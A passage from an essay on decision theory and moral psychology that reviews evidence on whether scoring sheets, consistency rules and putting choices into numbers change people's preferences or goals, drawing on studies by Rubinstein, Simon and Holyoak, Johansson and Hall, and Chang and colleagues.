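Williams doubted that moral attitudes could work in this way. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he objected to Hare that such attitudes form a person's character and affect how she sees the world. They have the effects the theory relies on only if she doesn't regard them purely as instruments. When Juan notices that Linda is unhappy, he has to see her unhappiness as a reason to go to her. If he also regards his response as a means to good results, it may move him less. The tightrope walker's task is easier because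 she has to keep a thought out of her mind for only a few minutes.

In reply to this kind of worry, Railton says that people move between personal and impersonal points of view, and that both help give their lives meaning. He also thinks love can benefit from some distance. A parent who favours one child, or a husband who is overprotective of his wife, may need to think impersonally to see what the other person needs. So if the standard has some influence on people's motives, it could improve a relationship by the criteria of the people in it.

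Vox's *The perils of trying to optimize your morality* describes what happens when the formula has much more influence on how people make decisions. The writer, who felt obliged to do the morally best thing in every decision, gave up a children's novel because of a suspicion that it would not be useful to anyone. A friend who had spent months caring for her partner's dying mother worried that she hadn't made the woman's last days as happy as possible, and wished she could be a robot. Some effective altruists felt horrible when they walked past homeless people. They wanted to help but suppressed the urge because their money could do more good in poorer countries.

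These are anecdotes, and they don't all show the same thing. The effective altruists still felt the urge to help, so the standard changed what they did without removing their sympathy. Abandoning the novel would be a goal change only if the writer no longer wanted to write it, which is unclear from the account. The writer also admits to a perfectionist streak. Moral optimisation may attract anxious people, in which case their distress would not show how it affects others.

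One way to test whether a standard has replaced an affection is to imagine that the standard no longer supports it. Suppose John and Juan both discover that their devotion to their wives does no good overall. John would lose his main reason for it. Juan would have a reason to change his life, but leaving his wife, Linda, would mean giving up something he still wanted for its own sake.

### Deciding in advance how to decide

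The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit developed a practical approach to the question of when to calculate. In a 1999 article, they discussed second-order decisions, in which people choose a strategy for handling later choices. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, classifies these strategies by how much thought they require in advance and at the time:

| Strategy | Thought in advance | Thought at the time | Example |
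|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rule | Much | Little | Never drinking before dinner |
| Small steps | Little | Little | Living together before deciding about marriage |
| Picking | Little | Little | Tossing a coin |
| Delegation | Little | Possibly much, by someone else | Leaving the choice to an expert |

A few decisions, such as whether to start a war, may deserve a lot of thought at both stages. Otherwise, Sunstein advises people to minimise the sum of decision costs, such as time and anxiety, and error costs, which depend on the number and severity of their mistakes. He warns that no single scale can measure all these costs. Firm rules suit people who face many similar decisions, while small steps are better for those who lack reliable information and fear unexpected harm.

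Ellen could calculate once, to decide whether to adopt a rule against working on Sundays, and then follow the rule without calculating again. Suppose that weighing each Sunday separately would always give her the right answer but take 1 unit of time and worry, or 50 units over 50 Sundays. Working out the rule takes 5 units, and following it keeps her at home on six Sundays when she should have worked, at a loss of 4 units each. She loses 29 units in all with the rule, so it is better even though it leads to more mistakes.

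Sunstein says that if optimal decisions cost nothing to make, it would be best to calculate in each case, leaving aside the need to plan ahead. Williams and Stocker would disagree, and John's marriage shows why. Even if his calculations were effortless and always correct, Anne might still be hurt to learn that he attends to her because of them. Sunstein's list of decision costs includes guilt and injury to self-perception, but John need not suffer either. An adequate account of the costs would need to include how a way of deciding affects a person's attitudes and relationships.

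Deciding in advance also has risks. Ellen may come to care about her Sunday rule for its own sake and refuse to help a colleague in an emergency. She could reduce this risk by adopting what Sunstein calls a presumption, which gives way when there is a strong enough reason. But then she has to judge whether each reason is strong enough, which brings back some of the weighing she wanted to avoid.

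## Whether there is a settled preference before the procedure asks for one

To fill in her scoring sheet, Ellen has to say how much pay matters to her compared with family time. Many psychologists think people often have no ranking of two options until they face a choice, and then work one out from whatever is in front of them. They call the result a constructed preference. Defenders and critics of formal procedures mostly assume instead that Ellen already has an answer, even if she finds it hard to put into numbers. If she had no view of what a free evening is worth in pounds, there was no view for the sheet to distort, and filling it in helps her form one.

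Both views have a problem if people have no settled preference before they use the procedure. Brown says that decision theory aligns a person's choices with their other judgements, but it can do that only if they hold those judgements independently of the analysis. The opposing claim, that making choices consistent changes people's goals, also holds only if people had an earlier preference for the procedure to replace.

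In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) accepts that people construct their preferences. He was responding to the statistician Leonard Savage, who extended expected-utility theory to cases in which people supply their own probabilities. Shafer concludes that an expected-utility analysis is "merely an argument" that compares a person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. In his view, the comparison may or may not convince the person, and a different argument is sometimes better.

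A constructed preference need not mean a constructed goal. An emigrant may value both freedom and security without ever having traded one against the other. Experiments on preference construction mostly measure prices, ratings and choices, so they are better evidence of how people make trade-offs than of what they want for its own sake.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In 2003, the behavioural economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a demonstration of what they called "coherent arbitrariness". According to *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), thinking about the digits of their social security numbers led people to name very different prices for goods such as a bottle of wine, but their valuations formed stable patterns afterwards.

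In an invented example, one person prices an ordinary bottle of wine at £8 and a fine one at £12, and another prices the same bottles at £20 and £30. Both would pay more for the better wine, and both would pass a test of consistency. So consistency with the rules of expected utility does not show that a person had her preferences before anyone asked about them.

Other researchers found a similar pattern when they asked people to pay to avoid pain. People consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount they would pay to avoid a given pain depended on how much cash they had and what other pain they might face. Someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain and, a few minutes later, 40p to avoid the same one. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people have essentially no idea how to relate money to experience, but want to be consistent.

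Even the answer scale on a form can influence a judgement. Hospital patients were less satisfied with their health when a question about how often they had a symptom offered answers from "never" to "more than twice a month", which made the symptom look rare. They may have taken the scale as information about what is normal, and someone who thinks procedures are neutral would call that a change of belief.

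These results fit the neutral view about goals. Everyone in the pain experiments wanted to avoid pain, especially the worse pain. But cost-benefit analysis requires a price as well as a ranking, and the price seems to have depended partly on the circumstances of the question. The results also fit poorly with the view that consistency changes goals, because people's later answers became orderly without replacing any earlier price. Ariely and his co-authors conjectured that stating a value in numbers might itself lead people to form consistent preferences afterwards.

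### Ratings that move while people choose

The weights and scores on a sheet are supposed to determine the choice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that influence also runs the other way. They asked 80 students to rate features of jobs, such as a long commute or a private office, for desirability from −5 to +5, and to rate the importance of each dimension from 0 to 8. The students did this before they knew of any offers. They then chose between two jobs:

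| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | Better |

To tip the choice, the researchers told half the students that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and told the other half the reverse. Of the students who heard that Splendor had the good location, 92% chose it. In the other group, 72% chose Bonnie's Best.

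After choosing, the students rated the same features again. They generally liked the features of the chosen job more, and those of the rejected job less, than before. They also tended to attach more importance to the dimensions on which the chosen job was better. Salary was the exception, perhaps because the students had firmer views about money or because the difference was small. It is hard to attribute these shifts to learning something about cubicles, since a lively neighbourhood does not make a cubicle more pleasant to work in.

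Simon and colleagues call such movements coherence shifts. In their explanation, a person adjusts many connected judgements together until they fit one another, and an emerging decision changes the ratings to match it. The shift also appeared in an overall measure, which they calculated by multiplying each feature's desirability by its importance, much as Ellen multiplies scores by weights.

The first experiment's result could still have been rationalisation after the choice. The second experiment tested this with another 80 students and left out the information about location. The researchers told the students to put off their decision because a corporation might buy one of the two firms and cancel its jobs. While they waited, the students rated the features and then reported which way they were leaning. They chose once they heard that the sale would not happen.

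Among those who chose Bonnie's Best, the overall score fell from −0.11 at the start to −0.23 during the wait and −0.27 after the decision, where lower numbers favour that job. About three quarters of the shift came before they decided. Among those who chose Splendor, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.08 and then to 0.11. Their rise before the decision was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for an early shift comes from only one of the two groups.

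Before seeing any offers, the students who later chose Bonnie's Best rated its features as more desirable than the other students did. The students had some preferences to begin with, and the choice strengthened those preferences.

If Ellen fills in her weights after she has read both offers, they may already favour the job she is drifting towards. She would then mistake the sheet's result for independent support for a decision she was already forming. She could reduce this risk by writing down the weights before she knows which job has which features. The students' ratings moved simply because they were choosing, without any formula, so the result is a stronger reason to distrust the inputs to a scoring sheet than to believe that scoring sheets change people.

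### How much of the shift lasts

A shift in preference has to outlast the decision to count as a change in goals. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job experiment with 28 students and tested them again a week later. By then, the students had read that both firms had moved out of state, so they had no choice left to defend. The chosen job's advantage on a composite of the desirability ratings rose from 0.41 at the start to 0.95 at the decision, then fell to 0.10 a week later, which was not reliably different from the starting figure.

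The importance ratings did not return as closely to their starting values. At the start, students gave an average importance of 5.7 both to the dimensions on which their chosen job was better and to those on which it was worse. At the decision, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75, a gap of about 0.4. With so few students, the remaining gap could easily be noise. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shifts receded within 15 minutes. The researchers conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and remain free to decide differently next time.

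Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, found that part of the shift lasted, at least for a short time. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks on a scale from 1 to 100, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rate all the snacks again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred. A second group rated both snacks on sliders and then clicked. A third group only used the sliders, and the higher rating counted as the choice. The shift below is the change in the chosen snack's rating minus the change in the rejected snack's rating.

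| How people chose | Average shift while choosing | Average shift in the final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | Not measured | 2.1 |
| Rated both, then clicked | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Rated both, and the higher rating counted | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The averages fell by about half in the second group and two thirds in the third. Lee and Holyoak report fading of 50% and 43%, but those figures are correlations between the shift during the choice and the change after it, so they do not measure how far the averages fell.

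The final column is the most relevant to formal procedures. People who had to score both snacks as they chose ended up with almost exactly the same lasting shift as people who just clicked. Scoring may have made them more confident, since average confidence was 74% among those who clicked and 77% and 83% in the other two groups. The similarity in lasting shift favours the neutral view, because scoring the options added almost nothing to the lasting effect of choosing. But choosing a snack takes seconds and involves no weights, so the result may not apply to a decision like Ellen's.

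Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that preferences can also seem to shift when they haven't. Suppose someone likes crisps a little more than pretzels but first rates both at 60. She chooses crisps. When she rates them again, crisps will probably come out ahead because her first ratings were inaccurate. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to argue that such inaccuracy can't explain all of their results. But they can't rule out that people made up their minds first and then set the sliders to match, or that some exaggerated the difference to make sure their choice registered.

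By the test of persistence, most of these shifts are not goal changes. A single use of a procedure seems unlikely to have a lasting effect on what someone wants, whatever rules it imposes. But the people in these experiments did not keep their ratings, whereas Ellen can save her sheet and use the same weights for her next decision. If the weights reflected a passing enthusiasm for job A, saving them would preserve a preference that would otherwise have faded, and she might come to treat it as settled.

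### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall study what people do when they believe they chose something they had rejected. In their basic experiment, they show someone two photographs of faces and ask which is more attractive. They then use a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and ask the person why they chose it. Most people don't notice the swap. Some explain their choice by features that only the rejected face has, such as a pair of earrings.

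In a later version, people chose again from the same pairs. Johansson and colleagues report that participants picked the same face 93% of the time when there had been no trick, but only 56% after a swap. Participants also gave higher ratings to the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, even when they later saw each face on its own. Because the experimenters decided which choices to reverse, this design avoids Chen and Risen's objection.

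The same method worked with hypothetical gambles, such as a choice between a 45% chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. The experimenters showed people their earlier answers with some reversed. Few people noticed, and when they faced the gambles again, their attitudes to risk had shifted toward the false answers.

Another of these experiments used, in effect, a scoring sheet. Before the 2010 Swedish general election, the researchers asked people in the street how they intended to vote and had them fill in an "election compass", a list of 12 statements on issues such as petrol tax. The answers added up to a score for the left or the right. The experimenter secretly replaced some of the answers with opposite ones, asked people to explain the altered answers, and then worked out the total with them.

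Participants noticed only 20% of the altered answers, and 91% of participants ended up with a total that favoured the side they had not intended to vote for. When asked again how they would vote, 10% switched from one bloc to the other and 22% went from a clear intention to being undecided, although nobody had offered them any political arguments.

The experimenters recorded intentions rather than votes, and did so within the same conversation. They describe their results as mere blips so far and accept that the effects might disappear among the other influences on voters and consumers. A person who switched may also have kept her political goals. If she thought the total accurately summarized her opinions, she had been misled about which side shared them, and she might have switched back when she learned of the trick.

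The experiment is more damaging to the safeguard that defenders of neutrality rely on. Brown and Galef expect a careful user to notice when a result feels wrong and look for the missing input, but most people in the experiment gave reasons for a result that was deliberately wrong. Their wish to be consistent did not protect their original preferences, because they were trying to be consistent with a false record. If Ellen typed the wrong weight into her sheet, she might well find reasons to agree with it.

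### Letting people correct themselves

Consistency rules can require someone to give up a preference. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must give up at least one of those preferences to remove the cycle. If she regards that preference as a mistake once she sees the conflict, the procedure has arguably helped her get what she wanted. If she defends it, following the rule would mean changing what she wants. Most tests of how people respond to such conflicts use choices that break the independence rule.

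The standard case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. One version uses a lottery with 100 tickets, of which the player draws one:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because D offers a much larger prize at almost the same odds. Savage's form of the independence rule, the sure-thing principle, forbids this combination. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they should not affect either choice. On the remaining 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

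Even Savage broke the rule when he first saw the problem, and then persuaded himself that he had made an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine his reasoning because some behavioural economists claim to identify the "latent preferences" of people who break such rules. These are roughly the preferences people would have if they made no errors. On that account, Savage found out what he had preferred all along. But he could also have had no firm preference between C and D until he reasoned his way to one, or he could have given up a real preference out of loyalty to his theory.

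In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against Savage's rule. People who broke the rule tended to keep breaking it, though the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran a similar test with 147 people and real incentives. They found that violations continued after they explained the rule's appeal.

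Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by first giving people an incentive to report which abstract rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider where their choices conflicted with the rules. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), participants could withdraw their support for the rule as well as change the choice. In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that a majority wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit, and inferred that most of the violations had been mistakes. The abstract of the published version has "many" in place of "a majority".

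Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60.0% of people selected all six standard rules and another 17.3% selected five. But 35.5% also selected at least one of the control rules included for comparison, as did about a third of those who selected all six standard rules. Some people may approve of almost any rule that sounds reasonable, in which case their approval of a rule is weak evidence that they have a settled preference for it.

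Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then let them reconsider the choices that broke the rules. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with all the rules except one, which concerned a counterfactual reference point (something a person might have had instead). Because this is a group average, many individuals may have changed nothing.

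A defender of neutrality can say that people who revised their choices cared about the rule and had failed to apply it. This is more convincing because Nielsen and Rehbeck also let people drop the rule. Either change would have made them consistent, and they usually changed the choice. But they had publicly endorsed the rule minutes earlier, and the photograph experiments suggest that people adjust their preferences to fit what they believe they have already said. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, which builds on the same design, counts a choice as a mistake if the person revises it to fit a rule, so it would do so even if the person had been talked into the rule.

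The evidence that consistency changes people's goals shows at most a change in their preferences between lotteries. A person can exchange D for C and still want money, security and an absence of regret as much as before. To show that her goals had changed, researchers would have to offer her new gambles some weeks later without mentioning the rules, and check whether she had also come to care less about certainty in other parts of her life.

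### When the corrected choice is worse to live with

People are more willing to defend their inconsistencies when they compare concrete cases. In 1993 the psychologist Deborah Frisch gave people 15 pairs of problems that differed only in ways decision theorists consider irrelevant. She then showed them each pair side by side and asked whether the difference justified treating the two problems differently. Keys and Schwartz, in *"Leaky" Rationality* (2007), report that in 14 of the 15 pairs, most of the people who had answered inconsistently said it did.

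One pair of cases concerned a boring film. Decision theorists say that the price of the ticket should not affect whether someone stays to the end, because she can't get the money back. Yet 67 people said they would leave if the film was free and stay if they had paid, and only two of them agreed, on reflection, that they should treat the cases alike. People were less sure about a problem that described a programme to fight a disease either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 of them die, which is the same outcome. Of the 40 who gave inconsistent answers to that problem, 21 thought they should treat the two versions alike.

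Keys and Schwartz argue that many such inconsistencies make sense because the way someone frames a choice also affects how she experiences the result, an effect they call leakage. Beef labelled "75% lean" tastes better to people than beef labelled "25% fat", so someone who prefers the first label isn't simply confused. In the film example, to use invented numbers, leaving might give someone an evening worth 5 and staying an evening worth 2. If she has paid for the film and regretting the waste would take away 4, leaving is worth only 1. A teacher who persuades her to leave would make her choices more consistent but give her an evening worth 1 instead of 2.

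Defenders of expected utility can reply that regret is part of the outcome and belongs in the calculation. The two films then have different outcomes, and staying for only one of them breaks no rule. Keys and Schwartz accept that this saves the rules but think it makes them nearly useless. Almost any change in how someone describes a choice may affect her experience, so hardly any two cases would count as the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed counting two problems as equivalent only if people consider them so on reflection. Keys and Schwartz doubt that people can judge this, because they are often unaware of what affects their experience, and because seeing two problems side by side can change how they think about both.

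Their own evidence has a similar weakness. Frisch's participants said the two films were different, but nobody measured how people felt after walking out of one. Some participants may have been defending an error they had just made.

Keys and Schwartz think people should sometimes change such feelings rather than give in to them. A man who is terrified of lifts has a good reason to take the stairs, but he would do better to lose his fear. They call this remedy "leak plugging". The film-goer could learn not to regret money she can't recover, and then leaving would suit her. She would then have changed her feelings to fit the rule, which is closer to what critics of consistency have in mind than revising a choice between lotteries.

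Learning one principle of good decision-making can make people more likely to violate another. Keys and Schwartz cite evidence that people who have learned to treat time and money as interchangeable are more likely to persist with something because they have already spent time on it. The economist Richard Thaler wondered whether people who learn to ignore past costs also stop living by "waste not, want not". If they had avoided waste only to save money, they would be giving up an unreliable rule of thumb. But some people hate waste for its own sake, and for them it would be a change of goal.

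## Whether putting a choice into numbers changes the choice

Anyone who uses a scoring sheet or a cost-benefit analysis has to put her choice into numbers before she can apply a rule to it. This step alone could affect her decision. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same facts in different forms and comparing their choices. The form often makes a large difference. But most of these experiments last only a few minutes, so they are much better evidence about choices than about goals.

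### The layoff survey

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (2006), in *A Sceptic's Comment on the Study of Economics*, worried that economics courses had become training in mathematical manipulation, and that this influenced students' views without their noticing. He asked students in Israel to imagine that they were vice-president of a pest control company with 196 workers whom it could dismiss. A recession had cut its profits, but it was still making money. The students had to recommend how many of the 196 to keep. One version of the question included a table of forecasts, with these rows among others:

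| Workers kept | Annual profit (millions of shekels) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 144 | 1.6 |
| 170 | 1.0 |
| 196 | 0.4 |

Keeping fewer than 100 workers would also have reduced profits. A student who cared only about profit would therefore keep 100 and dismiss 96. A student who chose 144 would give up a fifth of the highest possible profit to save 44 jobs.

The other version replaced the table with a formula. If the company kept x workers, its profit in millions would be 2√x − 0.1x − 8. To find the highest profit, a student sets the derivative, 1/√x − 0.1, equal to zero. Then √x = 10, so x = 100, and the profit is 20 − 10 − 8 = 2 million. The formula gives nearly the same profits as the table, and students who saw either version knew that the company would stay profitable without layoffs.

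Law and philosophy students saw only the table. Rubinstein assigned the other students to one version or the other at random, and the results were as follows:

| Group | Kept 100: table | Kept 100: formula | Kept 101–195: table | Kept 101–195: formula | Kept all: table | Kept all: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16% | 75% | 74% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| MBA | 33% | 73% | 55% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
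| Economics, Tel Aviv | 45% | 77% | 42% | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Economics, Hebrew University | 49% | 74% | 44% | 10% | 6% | 16% |

Economics students were about three times as likely as mathematics students to maximise profit when they saw the table, but about three quarters of every group did so when they saw the formula. Rubinstein found a similar gap between the table and the formula among economics PhD students, most of them at Harvard. Of the 44 who saw the table, 41% maximised profit, compared with 71% of the 28 who saw the formula. He also gave the table to some 4,000 readers of an Israeli business newspaper, and only 28% maximised profit, a far smaller share than among the mathematics students who saw the formula.

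### Explaining the effect of the formula

Dropout seems too small to explain the rise in the share of profit maximisers among mathematics students from 16% to 75%. Slightly more students quit the survey when they had the formula, and if those who cared about the workers also disliked algebra, this could have raised the share of maximisers among those who stayed. But to produce the whole rise, nearly four in five mathematics students would have had to quit, all of them people who would not have maximised profit. Only about one in five respondents quit overall.

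Rubinstein also excluded answers below 100, which he treated as errors. They made up 5% of answers to the table version and 10% of answers to the formula version. Even if all the excluded students given the formula had rejected profit maximisation, 67% of everyone who answered that version would still have chosen to maximise profit.

A better explanation is that the compromises were harder to see with the formula. The share of students who kept every worker barely fell in any group, and it rose among economics students at the Hebrew University. The share who kept between 101 and 195 workers fell much more. A student with the table could see that keeping 144 workers instead of 100 would cost the company 0.4 million shekels. A student with the formula would have had to think of trying 144 and then work out 2 × 12 − 14.4 − 8 = 1.6. She might have cared about the workers just as much but not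 realised how little it would cost to save some of their jobs.

This explanation works less well for the mathematics students, whose answers changed the most. They should have found it easiest to see that a smooth curve is nearly flat around its highest point, so a small move away from the maximum reduces profit only slightly. Keeping 121 workers, for example, would reduce profit by only 0.1 million.

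The students given the formula may instead have treated it as an exercise. They took a median of 217 seconds to answer, against 110 for students given the table, and probably spent much of the extra time on algebra. Some answered 25, which Rubinstein calls a mistake in solving for the maximum. A student gets 25 by taking the derivative of 2√x to be 1/(2√x). A student thinking about the company would have noticed that it would lose half a million shekels a year with 25 workers.

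Rubinstein also asked the students what a real vice-president would do. Many who maximised profit with the formula thought that a real vice-president would dismiss fewer workers. Among the PhD students given the formula, 71% maximised profit themselves, but only 27% expected a real vice-president to do so. Among those given the table, the figures were 41% and 51%. These groups were small, but the answers suggest that students who had just calculated the maximum still knew that the decision involved more than profit.

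A defender of neutrality can reply that the formula left something out. If a student values each job at w million shekels a year, she should maximise 2√x − 0.1x − 8 + wx, which is highest when √x = 1/(0.1 − w). If w is zero, she keeps 100 workers. At about 16,700 shekels a job, she keeps 144. At about 28,600 shekels, a little over six months' wages for one of these workers, she keeps all 196. So the same mathematics supports fewer layoffs once she includes everything she cares about.

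But most students did not correct for the omission, even though the mathematics students could easily have added the term. Brown's client noticed what his model left out when he chose Geneva for its school, but the students' answers count against relying on users to do this. They don't show that the students had stopped caring about the workers. The survey was hypothetical, and Rubinstein accepts that the answers may be unrelated to what people would do in practice. A manager who treated a real formula as an exercise could still dismiss people she would have kept if she had thought about them.

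### Repeating the survey

Brosig, Heinrich and colleagues (2010), in *Laying Off or Not?*, repeated the survey at two German universities. Among economics students, 40% of those shown the table maximised profit, compared with 70% of those shown the formula. The formula group were all advanced undergraduates, so it is fairer to compare them with the advanced students shown the table, of whom 33% maximised profit.

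Among students of other subjects, the share rose from 15% to 61%, but this comparison is much weaker. The formula group had only 28 of these students, all studying engineering at an advanced level, while the table group included beginners and students of many subjects, such as languages.

The researchers then asked the students what they would recommend if they were about to retire and had only this decision left to make. Among economics students with the formula, the share who maximised profit fell from 70% to 30%. Among those with the table, it fell from 40% to 23%, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in the layoffs they chose. In the small engineering group, the share fell from 61% to 32%.

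Brosig and colleagues conclude that many students had been thinking about the vice-president's own career. That may explain why the answers to both versions changed. It doesn't explain why the formula had increased layoffs, since the vice-president had the same career to protect in both versions. Perhaps the new question led students to think about the decision again instead of repeating the calculation. If they had developed a lasting devotion to profit, the mention of retirement probably wouldn't have changed their answers. But they may also have changed their answers because they were answering a question about the same company for the third time.

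Much smaller cues can also affect answers to this question. In *Large Effects of Small Cues* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2026), students in Israel and the United States did a five-minute word search before seeing the table. Those who searched for words such as "inflation" and "monopoly" kept about ten fewer workers, on average, than those who searched for neutral words. In a second experiment, students who searched for words such as "help" and "solidarity" kept eight to ten more. In Israel, the difference between economics students and others was 12 or 13 workers, not much larger than the effect of the word search.

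A word search is unlikely to have changed what anyone wanted for its own sake. Snir and colleagues think the words affected whether students saw the layoffs mainly as a business matter or as people losing their jobs. The formula may have worked partly the same way, by making the question look like homework, but it had a larger effect than the word search. In Rubinstein's survey, mathematics students dismissed 34 more workers on average with the formula than with the table.

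Students might also have guessed from the puzzles what the researchers hoped to find. Snir and colleagues answer that the words in the puzzles did not concern layoffs and that they had told students there was no right choice. They also say that the effects of such cues fade quickly, but they did not question the students again.

### When only one consideration has a number

Rubinstein's students saw profit as a number in both versions. Scoring sheets raise a further problem, because some considerations are easier to express in numbers than others. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments on this problem, with about 23,000 participants. Participants usually chose between two options, each better in one respect. The researchers randomly varied which respect they described in numbers and which in words or pictures.

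In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a $100 hotel with three stars and a $400 hotel with five. One group saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The other saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. In the first group, 33.0% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 51.6% in the second. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to favor the option that is better on whatever is shown as a number "quantification fixation".

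Another experiment included comparisons in which all the information was in the same form. Participants imagined they were managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" instead of percentages, and the researchers told them which percentage each phrase meant.

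| What participants saw as percentages | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

The difference between all numbers and all words was not statistically significant. The larger shifts appeared when participants saw only one of the two chances as a percentage. This helps the defender of neutrality, because a complete scoring sheet gives every criterion a number. Ellen's offer letters already state her salary in figures but probably describe the hours in words. Scoring family time as well as pay may reduce a bias she would have without the sheet. But anything she cares about that has no column is at the same disadvantage as the engineers' chances were when participants saw them only in words.

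The effect also appeared when real money was at stake. In one experiment, 701 people chose which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar. One charity was rated higher for finance and accountability, and the other for culture and community. The first charity received 56.7% of the choices when the finance rating was shown as a number, and 41.4% when the culture rating was. A version run on social media found a difference of similar size, but it attracted only 236 people instead of the planned 1,000, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

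### Why numbers have this pull

Chang and colleagues think that people give extra weight to numbers because numbers are easier to compare. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a park, one more beneficial and the other more efficient. Half saw simple scores, 75/100 and 25/100. The others saw the same proportions in an awkward form, 51/68 and 23/92. With simple scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the numbers no longer got extra weight and the difference reversed slightly.

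In a nationally representative American sample, people who said they were comfortable with numbers also showed a stronger effect, but actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. Training people to calculate accurately might therefore do little to reduce the effect, and could strengthen it if the training mainly made them more confident.

Ease of comparison is probably not the whole explanation. The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe an experiment in which participants saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. When the hotel was expensive, 72.4% chose to book it if its rating was given as a number, and 40.2% if its price was. The researchers had told participants the range of prices and ratings on the website, so they could still compare the hotel's numbers with that range. For the cheap hotel, it made no reliable difference which attribute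 was given as a number. Chang and colleagues accept that the effect probably has several causes, and they found weak evidence that people remember numbers slightly better.

In one experiment, the researchers described two restaurants to 500 people and asked whether the cost of a meal or the travel time mattered more. When cost appeared as a number, 72.4% said cost mattered more, and when travel time appeared as a number, 76.4% said cost did. In a separate experiment with the same restaurants, changing which of the two appeared as a number clearly affected which restaurant people chose. Numbers apparently changed people's decisions without changing what they said was important. This resembles Nguyen's application capture, except that his academic judges by a metric for years, while these participants made a single choice.

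People also seem to have trouble correcting for the effect. It remained when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing, and when the researchers drew attention to how much the options differed. In another experiment, participants chose a worker to answer trivia questions for them and earned five cents for each correct answer. They saw the candidates' scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles. The maths score was the better predictor, but participants relied on it less when only the angles score was shown as a number, and they earned 6% less as a result. They wanted the money either way, so the numbers made them worse at pursuing a goal they already had.

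The main finding is well supported for choices of this kind, although the same research team ran all 21 experiments. The results might differ in a few cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may resist numbers where measurement seems distasteful, such as when choosing a romantic partner.

### Working for points

So far the numbers have described things people wanted or cared about. People can also be rewarded with numbers, such as points they can exchange for something else. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) call such a reward a medium, which has no value except for what it can buy, and find that adding one can change which option people choose.

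AcaWiki's summary of *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to earn a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to earn a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. For a second group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla or 100 points for the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task, although the work and the ice cream were the same.

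The points made the longer task look like a better deal, at about 14 points a minute instead of 10. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage and describe two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain reward look certain, as when someone is sure to earn 100 points but does not know what they will be worth. It can also hide diminishing returns. If Ellen earns the same number of points for each hour of overtime, the tenth hour looks as worthwhile as the first, even if the first pays for something she needs and the tenth for something she will barely use.

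The students could have been using the points as a rough guide to which ice cream was better, rather than wanting points for their own sake. People often judge products by price in the same way, assuming that the more expensive one is better. A student who used the points this way would lose interest in the extra 40 once she learned that they did not reflect quality. If she kept collecting points that she could not exchange for anything, it would be more plausible that the points themselves had become her goal.

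There is also less evidence for this finding than for quantification fixation. According to AcaWiki, three other studies in the paper had similar results. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite the paper, together with later work by van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda, to support the claim that a medium draws people's attention away from what they will eventually consume. Their citation shows that other researchers accept the finding, but it isn't a new test of it.

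### From a changed choice to a changed goal

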